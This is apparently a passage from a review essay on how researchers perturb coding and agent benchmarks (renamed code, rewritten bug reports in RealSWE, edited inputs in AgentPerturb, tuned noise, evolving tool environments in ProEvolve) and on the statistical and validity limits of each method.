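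Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' familiarity with the original repositories. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of 110 tasks created after its release, with or without the changes. But this model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportion here would be only four or five tasks, which a sample of 110 can't reliably rule out. The new names may also be less informative. For example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, which no longer suggests a database query.

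Drăgoi chose new names that fit the code's purpose and found no significant loss in agents' success. Claude Code and Codex made ten attempts at each version of 25 Java tasks, and their average success changed by −0.3 to +2.6 points. The renaming covered only files near the fix, so the agents could still see some familiar code.

### What the variants cost

Mahmud and colleagues don't report what it cost to generate variants. The sampler only parses and rewrites files, apart from one language-model call per task to extract keywords, so the rollouts almost certainly cost far more. Drăgoi's 1,960 rollouts cost about $1,200, or roughly 61 cents each, not counting the language model that suggested names. They took more than 570 hours of computing time, including about 425 hours to build the projects and run their tests.

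## Bug reports rewritten by a language model: RealSWE

Researchers can also rewrite the bug report and leave the repository unchanged. The reports in SWE-bench are issues from GitHub, a website where developers store open-source code and discuss problems. Many are long and carefully structured because their writers wanted other developers to understand them. People who use a coding agent are more likely to type a short request such as "this crashes on empty input, fix it".

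*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) used usage records from a popular chat-based coding assistant to turn formal issues into chat-style requests. It covered SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript part of Multi-SWE-bench and a private set of C# tasks. Scores on the original issues overestimated some models' abilities by more than 50% on the public benchmarks, and by about 10–16% on the private one. These figures appear to be relative, so a model that solved 60% of the original tasks and 40% of the rewritten ones would count as overestimated by 50%.

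Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) object that this rewriting changed several properties at once. If a request becomes shorter and more casual and also loses its error message, you can't tell from a lower score which change mattered. Their system, RealSWE, changes the information and the style separately.

### How people write to coding agents

The real requests come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents. Kim and colleagues took the first request in each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They then removed those that weren't the user's own writing, mostly plans generated by an agent or prompts wrapped in text by a tool, which left 718.

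GPT-5.4 then labelled the information in these requests and in the benchmark issues. For bug reports, the five fields and their frequencies were:

| Field | Real requests | Benchmark issues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement, including error messages | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment, such as software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
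| Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |

Feature requests have only three fields: the requested feature, the motivation and additional information. 8.9% of real feature requests included a motivation, compared with 96.1% of those in the benchmarks.

Real requests also differed from benchmark issues in style. About 87% of real requests were casual and 51% were mainly commands, while 94% of benchmark issues were formal and 89% were mainly statements. The developers in *SWE-chat* work on public repositories and chose to install the logging tool, so people working on private company code may write differently.

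### Sorting first, rewriting second

RealSWE uses GPT-5.4 for four steps:

1. It classifies the issue as a bug report, a feature request or neither.
2. It removes headings and instructions left over from GitHub's issue forms.
3. It assigns each remaining line to exactly one field without changing the text. A block of code stays in one piece, and anything that fits nowhere else becomes additional information.
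4. It rewrites the fields in the commonest style among real users: casual, imperative, confident and not in the first person. Code, error messages and file paths must stay the same.

A program can then join any of the rewritten fields on demand.

As an example, take an issue about pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints it. The following split and rewording are illustrations, not RealSWE's own output:

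| Field | Original content | Rewritten field |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | pyreverse doesn't read type hints, which is unhelpful when a default value is `None` | "Make pyreverse read type hints. It ignores them, even when the default is `None`." |
| Desired behaviour | The output should include something like `a : String` | "Show something like `a : String`." |
| Reproduction | A short class with the parameter `a: str = None` | Same code |
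| Environment | pylint 1.6.5, Python 3.6.0 | "Using pylint 1.6.5 with Python 3.6.0." |

The shortest variant contains only the first rewritten field, the problem statement. Adding the second field tells the agent the desired behaviour, and adding the code also lets it reproduce the problem. If the problem statement is always present, the other four fields of a bug report give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the other two fields of a feature request give 2² = 4.

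This order of work makes the model's output easier to control. The researcher chooses what to omit and a program removes it, whereas a prompt such as "make this report vaguer" would leave that choice to the model. The sentence about desired behaviour also has the same wording in every variant that includes it, so two variants that differ by one field differ in nothing else.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, used the more direct method of having GPT-5 rewrite each of 500 issues three times, leaving out different kinds of information each time. The new text can read naturally despite the missing information, but the model may also reword or lose information it was supposed to keep. They checked 50 of the 1,500 rewrites by hand.

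Removing one field from a RealSWE bug report can remove anything from a sentence to a page of text, so the amount of information lost varies. Style is also harder to control than content. When a second model compared the texts before and after rewriting, it rated the new version more imperative in 97.4% of pairs and more casual in 80.8%, but more confident in only 43.7%. The target style is also the same for every variant, although only about half of real requests are commands.

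### Validation and attrition

For each step that used a language model, two annotators examined 100 samples and agreed on a final judgement. The classification was correct in 95% of cases, and removing the form text caused a serious loss of the user's own words in 1% of cases.

Kim and colleagues used a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to grade the sorting and rewriting in all candidate tasks on a three-point scale. It agreed with the annotators on 97% of 372 sorted fields, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly all of those fields were fine. More informatively, it caught four of the five fields to which the annotators gave the lowest score.

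The annotators found no serious failures in 100 rewritten tasks, so the true rate of serious failures is probably below about 3%. But a sample without serious failures can't show whether the judge would detect them. The judge missed the only minor loss of information the annotators found.

Most issues never reached this stage, because a task needs every field to support every combination:

| Stage | Tasks left |
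|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro | 1,231 |
| After removing two that were neither bugs nor feature requests | 1,229 |
| With every field present | 403 |
| After removing those that the judge gave the lowest score | 381 |

Only 302 issues had every field in their original text. Another 101 lacked only the environment, so Kim and colleagues took those details from the container, the packaged software environment in which the agent works. The pyreverse issue, as split above, has nothing in the additional information field, so it would not have qualified.

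The final 381 task families, each containing one bug or feature and all its variants, consist of 192 bug reports and 189 feature requests. They are harder than the excluded tasks, since DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them in their original form and 63.0% of the excluded ones. They also come from unusually complete issues, which may describe different kinds of bug than short issues do.

### A fall of 6.4 points

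To make a fixed benchmark, Kim and colleagues picked one variant from each family. About three-quarters of these contain only the problem statement or the requested feature, and the rest include other information as well. The selected variants average 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 of real requests.

Seven models attempted each original task and each variant three times, all with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold:

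| Model | Original | RealSWE | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average fall was 6.4 percentage points, with 9.1 for bug reports and 3.7 for feature requests. Bug reports make up about half of these tasks but 69% of the original pool. Weighting the two figures by the pool's proportions would give an average fall of about 7.4 points.

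At the reported cost per task, these 16,002 rollouts cost about $1,800. Kim and colleagues don't report the cost of making the variants, but each task needs only a few model calls, and their outputs are reused in all of its combinations.

The evidence for a change in the ranking is weaker. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second place, and its position relative to Qwen3.7 Plus improved by 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3). But the seven models form 21 pairs, and at least one could easily show a shift of this size by chance. The study also left out the strongest models available at the time, which might be better at working out what a vague request means.

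### Which information mattered

To find the cause of the fall, Kim and colleagues removed fields from the bug reports one at a time and tested four of the models. The averages below are calculated from their results:

| Version of the bug report | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original | 56% |
| All five fields, rewritten | 56% |
| Without additional information | 54% |
| Also without environment | 55% |
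| Also without reproduction steps | 54% |
| Problem statement only | 46% |

The versions in the first two rows contain the same information, so comparing them isolates the effect of wording. The average change was zero for bug reports and −1.8 points for feature requests. Changes for individual models ranged from −3.9 to +0.9 points, and none was statistically significant. The confidence intervals still allow an effect of about five points for one model on the bug reports, and the test covered only one new style.

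Removing additional information, environment and reproduction steps together lowered success by only 1.8 points. It is unsurprising that removing the environment details had little effect, since the agent works inside the environment and can look up the versions itself. For at least 79 of the 192 bug reports, the missing details had come from that environment.

Removing the desired behaviour lowered scores by another 8.0 points on average, with drops of 7.1 to 8.9 points across the models. In further tests with the two DeepSeek models, removing it lowered scores by 6.4 to 10.4 points, whichever other fields were present. Among feature requests, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points, but most of that came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only model with a statistically significant drop.

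Kim and colleagues advise users to state the desired behaviour, which seems sensible. They also conclude that ordinary benchmark scores overstate how well agents perform in real use, but whether this holds depends on why the agents failed.

### When the request no longer contains the answer

Removing a field from a bug report doesn't change the tests. The tests are a valid check if the code changes that pass them are the same ones that would satisfy the request. Rewording the request should leave that set of changes the same. Deleting a condition can allow more changes to satisfy the request, but the tests accept no more than before, so an agent can do everything the user asked and still fail.

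In the pyreverse example, the problem statement alone doesn't specify how the diagram should display the type. `a : str` would be as reasonable as `a : String`, but a strict test might accept only one. If 30% of bug reports became ambiguous like this, with two equally good solutions and tests that accepted only one, an agent that guessed would lose 0.54 × 0.30 × 0.5, or about 8 points. The 30% is invented, but the calculation shows that the whole effect could occur without the agent being confused.

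SWE-bench Pro is especially vulnerable to this problem. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had people add requirements to each task based on what its tests check. If a test checks for an exact error message, for example, the requirements include that message. A separate interface section gives the names that new functions and classes must have. When Deng and colleagues withheld both, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drops to tests that reject valid solutions.

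RealSWE still gives the agent the interface, which prevents failures caused by mismatched names. But it merges the requirements with the issue before sorting the lines into fields, so deleting the desired-behaviour field can delete the exact message that a test expects. At least 45% of RealSWE's tasks must come from SWE-bench Pro, because they use languages that SWE-bench Verified doesn't include. Kim and colleagues don't publish separate results for the two benchmarks, which would show whether the 8-point loss comes mainly from these added requirements.

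A study of SWE-bench Verified alone found a weaker effect. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, labelled the types of information in the benchmark's issues by hand and selected 65 issues that contained every type. They removed one or more types at a time. Two of the researchers then read every edited issue and repaired sentences that no longer made sense, such as those that still mentioned "this line" after the line of code had been removed.

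Removing the expected behaviour and reproduction steps together had no significant effect, though a moderate loss is still possible (odds ratio for success 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.21). Removing suggested fixes had a larger effect, with an odds ratio of 0.65. When the expected behaviour was removed, a suggested fix usually remained and may have made the expected behaviour obvious. RealSWE has no separate field for suggested fixes, so they could have ended up under desired behaviour.

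The choice of fields also limits the comparison with Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who found that error information predicted success best and expected behaviour less well, although the confidence intervals overlapped. RealSWE treats error messages as part of the problem statement and never removes them, so it can't measure how much they help.

### Faults that were there already

Some of the original tasks are underspecified even with their full text. In the pyreverse task, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue doesn't mention. An agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails whichever version of the issue it receives.

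OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro at about 30%. Tasks that no agent can pass lower the scores on both the original and the rewritten bug reports, so they don't explain the drop from one to the other. Tasks whose full text is barely clear enough are a bigger concern, because deleting some of that text could make them unfair.

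None of RealSWE's validation steps checks whether a shortened request still specifies what the tests require. The judge compares the full text, with every field present, before and after rewriting. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) offers a suitable criterion: a task is underspecified if the agent would need information that appears only in the gold patch or the tests.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a way to automate a similar check. A language model reads the agent's instructions and the tests, then scores how far the tests go beyond the instructions. A score of 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message or a particular order. Running this check on every shortened variant would show how much success falls on the tasks that remain fair. But the model doesn't see the repository, where nearby code may make the intended behaviour clear,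 so it would probably reject some fair tasks.

Another solution is to remove information only when the agent has a way to recover it, as in AgentPerturb. RealSWE's agents work from a single message, although real users can often answer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested how much asking questions helps, using the open model Seed OSS 36B. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% when information was missing and it couldn't ask. In a separate test on 500 shortened issues, a small model first asked a simulated user who had the full text an average of three questions. The agent then solved 36.8% of the issues, which was 88% of the number it solved when given the complete text.

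## Language-model edits audited by a second model: AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent question a simulated user when an edit removes something it needs, whereas RealSWE removes information from a request without giving the agent anyone to ask. *AgentPerturb* also edits more than the request, including the agent's procedures and tool descriptions. One language model writes each edit, and another decides whether the result is still a fair test.

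### Four targets and three types

An edit has one of four targets: the user's message, the procedures for doing the work, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. It can remove needed information, add irrelevant information or replace correct information with something wrong. Four targets and three types give 12 families of variants, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with a coding task:

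| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Omits how long a cache should keep data | Adds an earlier request about deployment | Names the branch `release` instead of `main` |
| Procedures | Omits a required approval | Keeps an obsolete review process beside the current one | Says to merge before testing |
| Context | Drops an earlier error trace | Adds discussion of an unrelated repository | Attributes a setting to the wrong module |
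| Tool descriptions | Hides a required argument | Lists the same operation under several names | Lists `search-code`, though the server knows only `search_code` |

The correct outcome should stay the same in all 12 families, but the wrong-branch example seems to break that rule. If the user asks for a change on `release`, an agent that makes it there has followed the request but will fail a check of `main`. The variant is fair only if something else in the task shows that the user meant `main`.

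The prompt Xu and colleagues use to write edits is stricter than their example. It limits incorrect edits to recognisable slips, such as a misspelling or a wrong naming convention, and forbids changes to the answer.

### One variant from selection to audit

One task comes from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It asks how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its EBITDA, a measure of yearly profit. The buyer pays only 4.5 times EBITDA for a company with an EBITDA of $466 million. If the market then values that company's profit at the buyer's multiple, the gain in millions of dollars is:

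(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

To make a variant, DeepSeek-V4-Pro first reads the task and selects a suitable target and type. In this variant, the target is context and the type is missing information.

A model then writes the edit, using a list of permitted changes with demonstrations. For missing context, it can remove one confirmed fact or a whole turn of the conversation. APEX-Agents tasks have no earlier conversation, so the model first invents one that fits the task and then edits it. In this example, the conversation includes a rough plan for the calculation, and the edit deletes the buyer's multiple from the plan. A program puts the new text into a copy of the task, so the model never modifies the grader's files.

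Xu and colleagues then adapt the evaluation. The correct answer is still 5,871.6, but they add a note that the agent must ask for the missing multiple, which the simulated user then supplies. For redundant and incorrect edits, they keep the benchmark's original check.

Finally, a model that took no part in the writing compares the original task with the variant. It accepts the variant only if all four of these conditions hold:

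- only the chosen target has changed
- the goal and the correct answer are the same
- at least one route still leads to that answer
- the task still runs.

If any condition fails, the pipeline rejects the edit and generates a new one. If the benchmark has its own validators, such as a format check for tool descriptions, those run too.

The agent in this example never asked for the multiple. It calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds. The request included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, but the agent dismissed it as irrelevant.

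### When the agent should ask

Xu and colleagues say that the agent must request the multiple, but the value, 17.1, still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. Looking it up there would have been as good as asking, and arguably better.

It is unclear whether an agent that found the number itself, without asking the user, would pass. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the grader, which is given the agent's output but not the steps that led to it. On its own, that grader would accept 5,871.6 whether or not the agent had asked. But if the added note requires the agent to ask, an agent that found the number itself would fail. Xu and colleagues publish their prompts for selecting, writing and auditing edits, but not one for the simulated user.

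Variants that require the agent to ask a question also need to be paired with tasks that don't, because otherwise an agent that always asks would look ideal. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) tests agents on both. One of its data-science tasks is to predict the number of bicycles rented, which is recorded in a column called `count`. The ambiguous variant renames this column `val_1`, adds a decoy column called `val_2` with the same distribution of values, and instructs the agent to predict "value". The agent can ask one question of fewer than 50 words before building a model.

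Five agents that couldn't ask questions chose the wrong target in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks, about as often as a coin toss would. Asking questions recovered much of the lost performance. But prompts that encouraged questions also made the agents ask about clear tasks, while prompts that were more cautious about asking made them guess on ambiguous ones.

### How reliable is the auditor?

Xu and colleagues don't name the model that audits AgentPerturb's edits or give its rejection rate, and they report no human audit of the variants. A low rejection rate could mean that the edits were good or that the auditor was lenient, so the rate would be most useful alongside a sample that people had checked. Kim's team did this for RealSWE's judge. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses a stronger test for models that look for faults in benchmarks, comparing their findings with corrections that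 experts made independently.

A program can check the first of the auditor's four conditions by comparing files. It is much harder to tell from reading a task whether it is still solvable, especially if the missing fact may be in a folder of documents. Each simulated workplace in APEX-Agents has an average of 166 files.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, run agents on the variants instead of relying on a model's opinion. A language model identifies pieces of information in the instruction, and the pipeline deletes one or two of them. Several attempts at each candidate then show what the deletion did. For TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, the results were:

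| What happened | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Every attempt failed, without settling on a new task | 146 |
| Some attempts succeeded and the final states varied | 54 |
| Every attempt succeeded | 15 |
| The deletion had created a different, valid task | 18 |

The last group makes up about 8% of the 233 candidates. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request with a different answer. An agent that fulfilled the new request would fail the original check, so Pu and colleagues discard such variants. Here too, they use a language model to judge whether the attempts completed a new task, but it can examine what the agents did.

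A failed trial run on a variant doesn't show that the deleted information mattered if the agent also fails the task with the full instructions. Pu and colleagues considered 33 TheAgentCompany tasks, but the reference agents had completed only 7 of them with the full instructions, so the researchers selected tasks on which agents made partial progress. A useful extra test would be to give the information back and see whether the agent then succeeds.

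Stoisser and colleagues instead had people review every variant. They also repeated the model-based part of the review with models from other families, in case Claude, which had edited the prompts, judged its own edits too leniently. Agreement with the final human labels was similar across families.

AgentPerturb also does not publish the cost of generating its variants. Selecting, writing and auditing 600 variants would take about 1,800 model calls, plus any retries. The experiment needed 6,500 agent runs, each with many calls, so generation was probably a small part of the total cost.

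### Ten models on 50 tasks

Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of work across applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. Each task had one variant from every family, so each model attempted 25 original tasks and 300 variants per benchmark, once each. All ten models used the same scaffold, Codex CLI. APEX-Agents scores include partial credit, while Toolathlon scores count only complete successes:

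| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, variants | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
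| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Scores fell by an average of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon in relative terms, or by 15.3 and 6.6 percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that Toolathlon had the larger drop, but this is true only in relative terms, because its starting scores were lower.

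All ten models' scores fell on both benchmarks. If the variants had no effect and each score were as likely to rise as to fall, the chance of all ten falling on a given benchmark would be 1 in 1,024. The losses of individual models are less certain because each original score comes from one attempt at each of 25 tasks. GLM-5.2, for example, passed four of the original Toolathlon tasks, or 16%. That score has a standard error of up to 7.3 points, compared with a drop of 8.9 points.

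Part of the loss may also come from the conversation or rough plan that AgentPerturb invents for tasks that had none. If the 25 original runs didn't include an undamaged version of this text, the comparison combines the effect of adding the text with the effect of damaging it. Running each task with the undamaged text would separate the two effects.

### The most damaging families

Five of the models have results for each family. On APEX-Agents, incorrect procedures did the most damage, but only slightly more than several other families. Each family has 125 runs across the five models, so the order could be due to chance. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message was by far the most damaging.

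Toolathlon's instructions may explain this. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *The Tool Decathlon*) kept them short and vague on purpose, leaving the agent to infer details from the data it finds. Any details the instructions do include are therefore likely to matter. In one task, the agent runs students' homework programs and awards 10 points if they work and 0 if they don't. If a hypothetical edit removed the "10", the agent would have to find the number elsewhere, ask or guess, and Toolathlon's fixed script would reject a wrong guess.

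Xu and colleagues treat failures on incorrect information as a lack of verification, but employers also expect agents to follow the plans they are given. In one APEX-Agents case, an agent had to decide whether a company needed to make an additional regulatory filing. The edit changed a rough plan in the carried-over context so that it directed the agent to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings. The agent relied on a draft memo and reached the wrong conclusion. How far an agent should distrust its instructions is partly a matter of policy, which a single pass or fail can't settle.

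### Few tasks and no scale of strength

The 300 variants per benchmark provide much less evidence than 300 independent tasks would. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed seven original Toolathlon tasks, and Xu and colleagues found that it failed 20 of the 84 variants of those tasks. The 64 it passed account for essentially all of its 21.4% score, so it almost never passed a variant of a task it had failed in its original form. This implies a correlation of about 0.7 between variants of the same task. By the formula for correlated variants, 300 variants are then equivalent to about 35 independent tasks.

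The same calculation doesn't work for APEX-Agents, where this model's score fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Over 300 runs, that drop equals 123 full successes, yet Xu and colleagues found only ten variants that the model failed after passing the original. Lost partial credit would have to explain nearly all of the rest.

AgentPerturb examined these 30 failures in detail. The agent never expressed doubt in 27 of them, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that its input had been altered. Successful runs weren't examined in the same way, so the results can't show whether agents that notice a problem recover more often. Because these were single attempts, some of the failures might also have happened on the unchanged task.

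The choice of tasks also limits the results. Xu and colleagues say they used all 25 APEX-Agents tasks, but Vidgen and colleagues published 480. Xu and colleagues kept only the Toolathlon tasks for which every run finished within their computing budget, which may have excluded the slowest ones.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have an advantage, since it both selected edits and was one of the models tested. It lost only 4.4% on APEX-Agents, but Kimi-K3 lost less, and its 24.7% loss on Toolathlon was close to the average. Its influence as selector was probably small, because the experiment used all 12 families for every task.

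AgentPerturb also has no setting for perturbation strength. Some of its instructions specify amounts, such as at least 300 words of irrelevant background or three to six fake tools, but these amounts have no common scale. In contrast, Pu and colleagues can set the number of pieces to remove from a task. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of a set of tool-use tasks with one piece missing and 38.7% with two, although it had always solved the original tasks within three attempts.

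Xu and colleagues compared the sizes of tool edits for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing the tool entirely lowered it by 5.3. They suggest that a false description is harder to notice than a missing tool because the tool still works. But each figure comes from 19 variants, so the drops are net losses of four successes and one success, and the difference could easily be chance.

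### Noise tuned to cause failures

The model that writes AgentPerturb's edits is meant to make them plausible, and it does not test how much harm they do. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the most harmful edits. They identify common kinds of noise in logs of people using agents and group them into user noise, such as contradictory instructions, and tool noise, such as incomplete results. A language model generates the noise from a prompt. The researchers revise this prompt repeatedly to make a strong reference agent, such as o3, fail as often as possible while the task remains solvable, then use the final version for every agent.

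The researchers add the noise to the user's messages and the tools' replies during the run, so they can place an error early, in the middle or late in a task. AgentPerturb's auditor reviews finished variants before the run, but that isn't possible here because the exact text depends on what the agent does.

The 24 models lost 20.8% of their accuracy on average. Because Wang and colleagues tuned the noise to cause failures, this figure doesn't measure how much accuracy the models would lose under ordinary noise.

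AgentPerturb requires every task to stay solvable but doesn't explain how this is checked. In one example, a traveller asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The booking tool should report one bag in economy class, but the altered reply reports three bags in first class. Unless another source or a repeated call gives the correct allowance, even a careful agent would answer three.

Some results suggest that the noise did not always reach the agents. On the airline tasks, all 16 models listed have exactly the same score with and without "boundary probing", in which the user tests the limits of what the agent knows. On the in-store tasks, scores are also identical with and without redundant tool output. Independent runs would almost never produce so many exact ties, so either the noise had no effect or the tables repeat the original scores.

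## Language models that rewrite tools and databases

AgentPerturb can change a tool's description but not how the tool works. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the tools and the database behind them. Their system, ProEvolve, takes a simulated online shop or airline booking service and produces successive versions of it, as if the company were updating its software. Each version gets its own tasks.

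### Describing a shop as a graph

ProEvolve represents an environment as a graph whose nodes are database fields, such as `User.user_id` and `Order.order_id`. The edges are relations between fields, along with the tools that let an agent get from one to another. For example, an agent that knows a user's ID can look up that user's orders and then the products in them.

A graph edit adds or removes nodes and edges. ProEvolve uses three kinds:

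| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Adds a capability | Price alerts, with four new types of record and seven new tools |
| Saturation | Adds a shortcut | One tool that lists all refunds for an order |
| Deprecation | Removes data or tools | The shopping cart goes down for maintenance |

The graph shows what else an edit affects. Removing the cart deletes five fields, seven edges and five tools. A model editing the code directly could easily overlook one of those edges, which links each user's record to a cart.

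Li and colleagues applied the three edits in this order, 50 times for the shop and five times for the airline. Their count of 200 shop environments includes the starting shop 50 times, so 150 versions are new. Each environment has 15 tasks, which makes 3,000 shop tasks.

### One new tool, from graph to task

A program finds multi-step paths in the graph, and Claude Opus 4.5 picks the most useful ones and designs a shortcut tool for each. For example, without a shortcut, an agent has to find an order's return requests and open each one to see the refund amount. The new tool, `get_order_refund_summary`, takes an order number and returns the ID and refund amount of every return request.

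The same model then receives the old graph, the new graph and the existing code, and writes complete new code files. A simplified version of the tool might be:

```python
def get_order_refund_summary(self, order_id):
    if order_id not in self.db.orders:
        raise ValueError("Order not found")
    return [(r.request_id, r.refund_amount)
            for r in self.db.requests.values()
            if r.order_id == order_id]
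```

The model also uses the graph to list what needs testing, then writes the tests. One test might create an order with two refunds and check that the tool returns both. Another might check that an unknown order number causes an error.

To make a task, ProEvolve samples a connected part of the new graph, and the model generates a situation that fits it. For example, a customer might have returned two items from one order and received refunds of $20 and $15. ProEvolve creates the user, the order and both requests together so that their ID numbers match. The model then works through the task with the new tools, writing what the customer will say at each step and recording the facts that the tools return. These facts become the success criteria.

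During the evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 plays the customer. It moves to the next step only when it judges that the agent has found the required facts. The agent can use the shortcut or the longer route, because the criteria don't depend on which tools it calls. The agent's score is the share of steps it completes, so an agent that signs the customer in and finds the order but not the refunds gets 2/3.

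### Filtering out broken versions

Each new version goes through four checks:

1. A program confirms that every field in the graph exists and that an agent can reach the new tools.
2. The code has to compile, and its imports have to work.
3. The tests run.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the code makes the intended change.

When the second or third check fails, the coding model receives the error message and tries up to three times to patch the code. If some tests still fail, ProEvolve rejects the version only if a failure reveals a serious defect in the tools or data model, such as a missing function. No later version can build on a rejected one, so the defect doesn't spread. ProEvolve generates another series to replace it, so nobody has to repair it by hand.

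| | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| New versions | 150 | 15 |
| Unit tests passed | 90.8% | 93.1% |
| Versions without a serious defect | 144 (96.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |

The airline has only 15 versions, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. In the shop, four of the six rejected versions came from completion and two from deprecation. None came from saturation, probably because a shortcut needs no new types of record.

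Li and colleagues give two conflicting breakdowns of the failed tests. In the first, 51% of failures come from mistakes in the tests, 23% from unusual inputs, 10% from real faults in the tools and 16% from other causes. The second covers 810 failures out of 7,315 tests in the shop, which implies a pass rate of 88.9%. It attributes 36% of the failures to the tests, 58% to unusual inputs and 6% to serious defects. In both, most failures did not come from seriously broken tools. In one faulty test, for example, the model tried to create a "morning" delivery slot, which the shop doesn't have.

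The number of failed tests is a poor guide to the number of bugs. One version used Python's `timedelta` without importing it, and that mistake caused 36 of the 48 failures in the "serious" category.

### What the tests can't establish

The tests ran every changed line of code, but a line can run and still give the wrong result. The prompt for writing tests also calls for a stand-in database, so a tool can pass without handling the shop's real data.

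A more basic problem is that one model writes the code, the tests and the tasks. For example, if the shop keeps a refund amount on requests that it later rejects, the tool above would list those amounts as refunds, and the model might not test for this. The error could then reach the success criteria, because ProEvolve takes them from the tools' output. The benchmark would then fail an agent that correctly left out the rejected request and pass one that repeated the inflated total.

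Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often model-written tests pass on faulty code and fail on the correct code. They planted faults in 145 past code changes from three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would have discouraged a repair. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. ProEvolve should do better because its test plan comes from the graph, but that doesn't help if the model misinterprets the graph or the graph is wrong.

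Code that runs can still contain many bugs. *Agent World Model* (2026) used a language model to generate 1,000 environments from scratch for training agents, at about 57 cents each. More than 85% of the databases and programs ran on the first attempt. But when two other models inspected 100 environments, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. They judged that these bugs blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively. Many of the bugs involved unusual inputs and wouldn't count as serious defects in ProEvolve, so the 96.0% figure should not be read as the share of versions without bugs.

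The model judge in ProEvolve also seems to miss problems. It rated 200 sampled tasks on four criteria, including whether each step was possible, and gave none of them a failing score. Yet when Li and colleagues examined steps that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed, about 20–25% required something that no tool could do, such as starting work in a warehouse. This agent failed about 51% of all steps in the shop, so impossible steps may have lowered its score by 10 to 13 percentage points. The judge was more critical of the code, finding that it only partly covered the changes in the graph in 53% of the 30 shop edits reviewed.

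### Measuring diversity and difficulty

ProEvolve measures diversity by the Jaccard distance between two sets of tools, A and B:

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.976 across the shop series and 0.867 for a baseline in which the same model added features without a graph.

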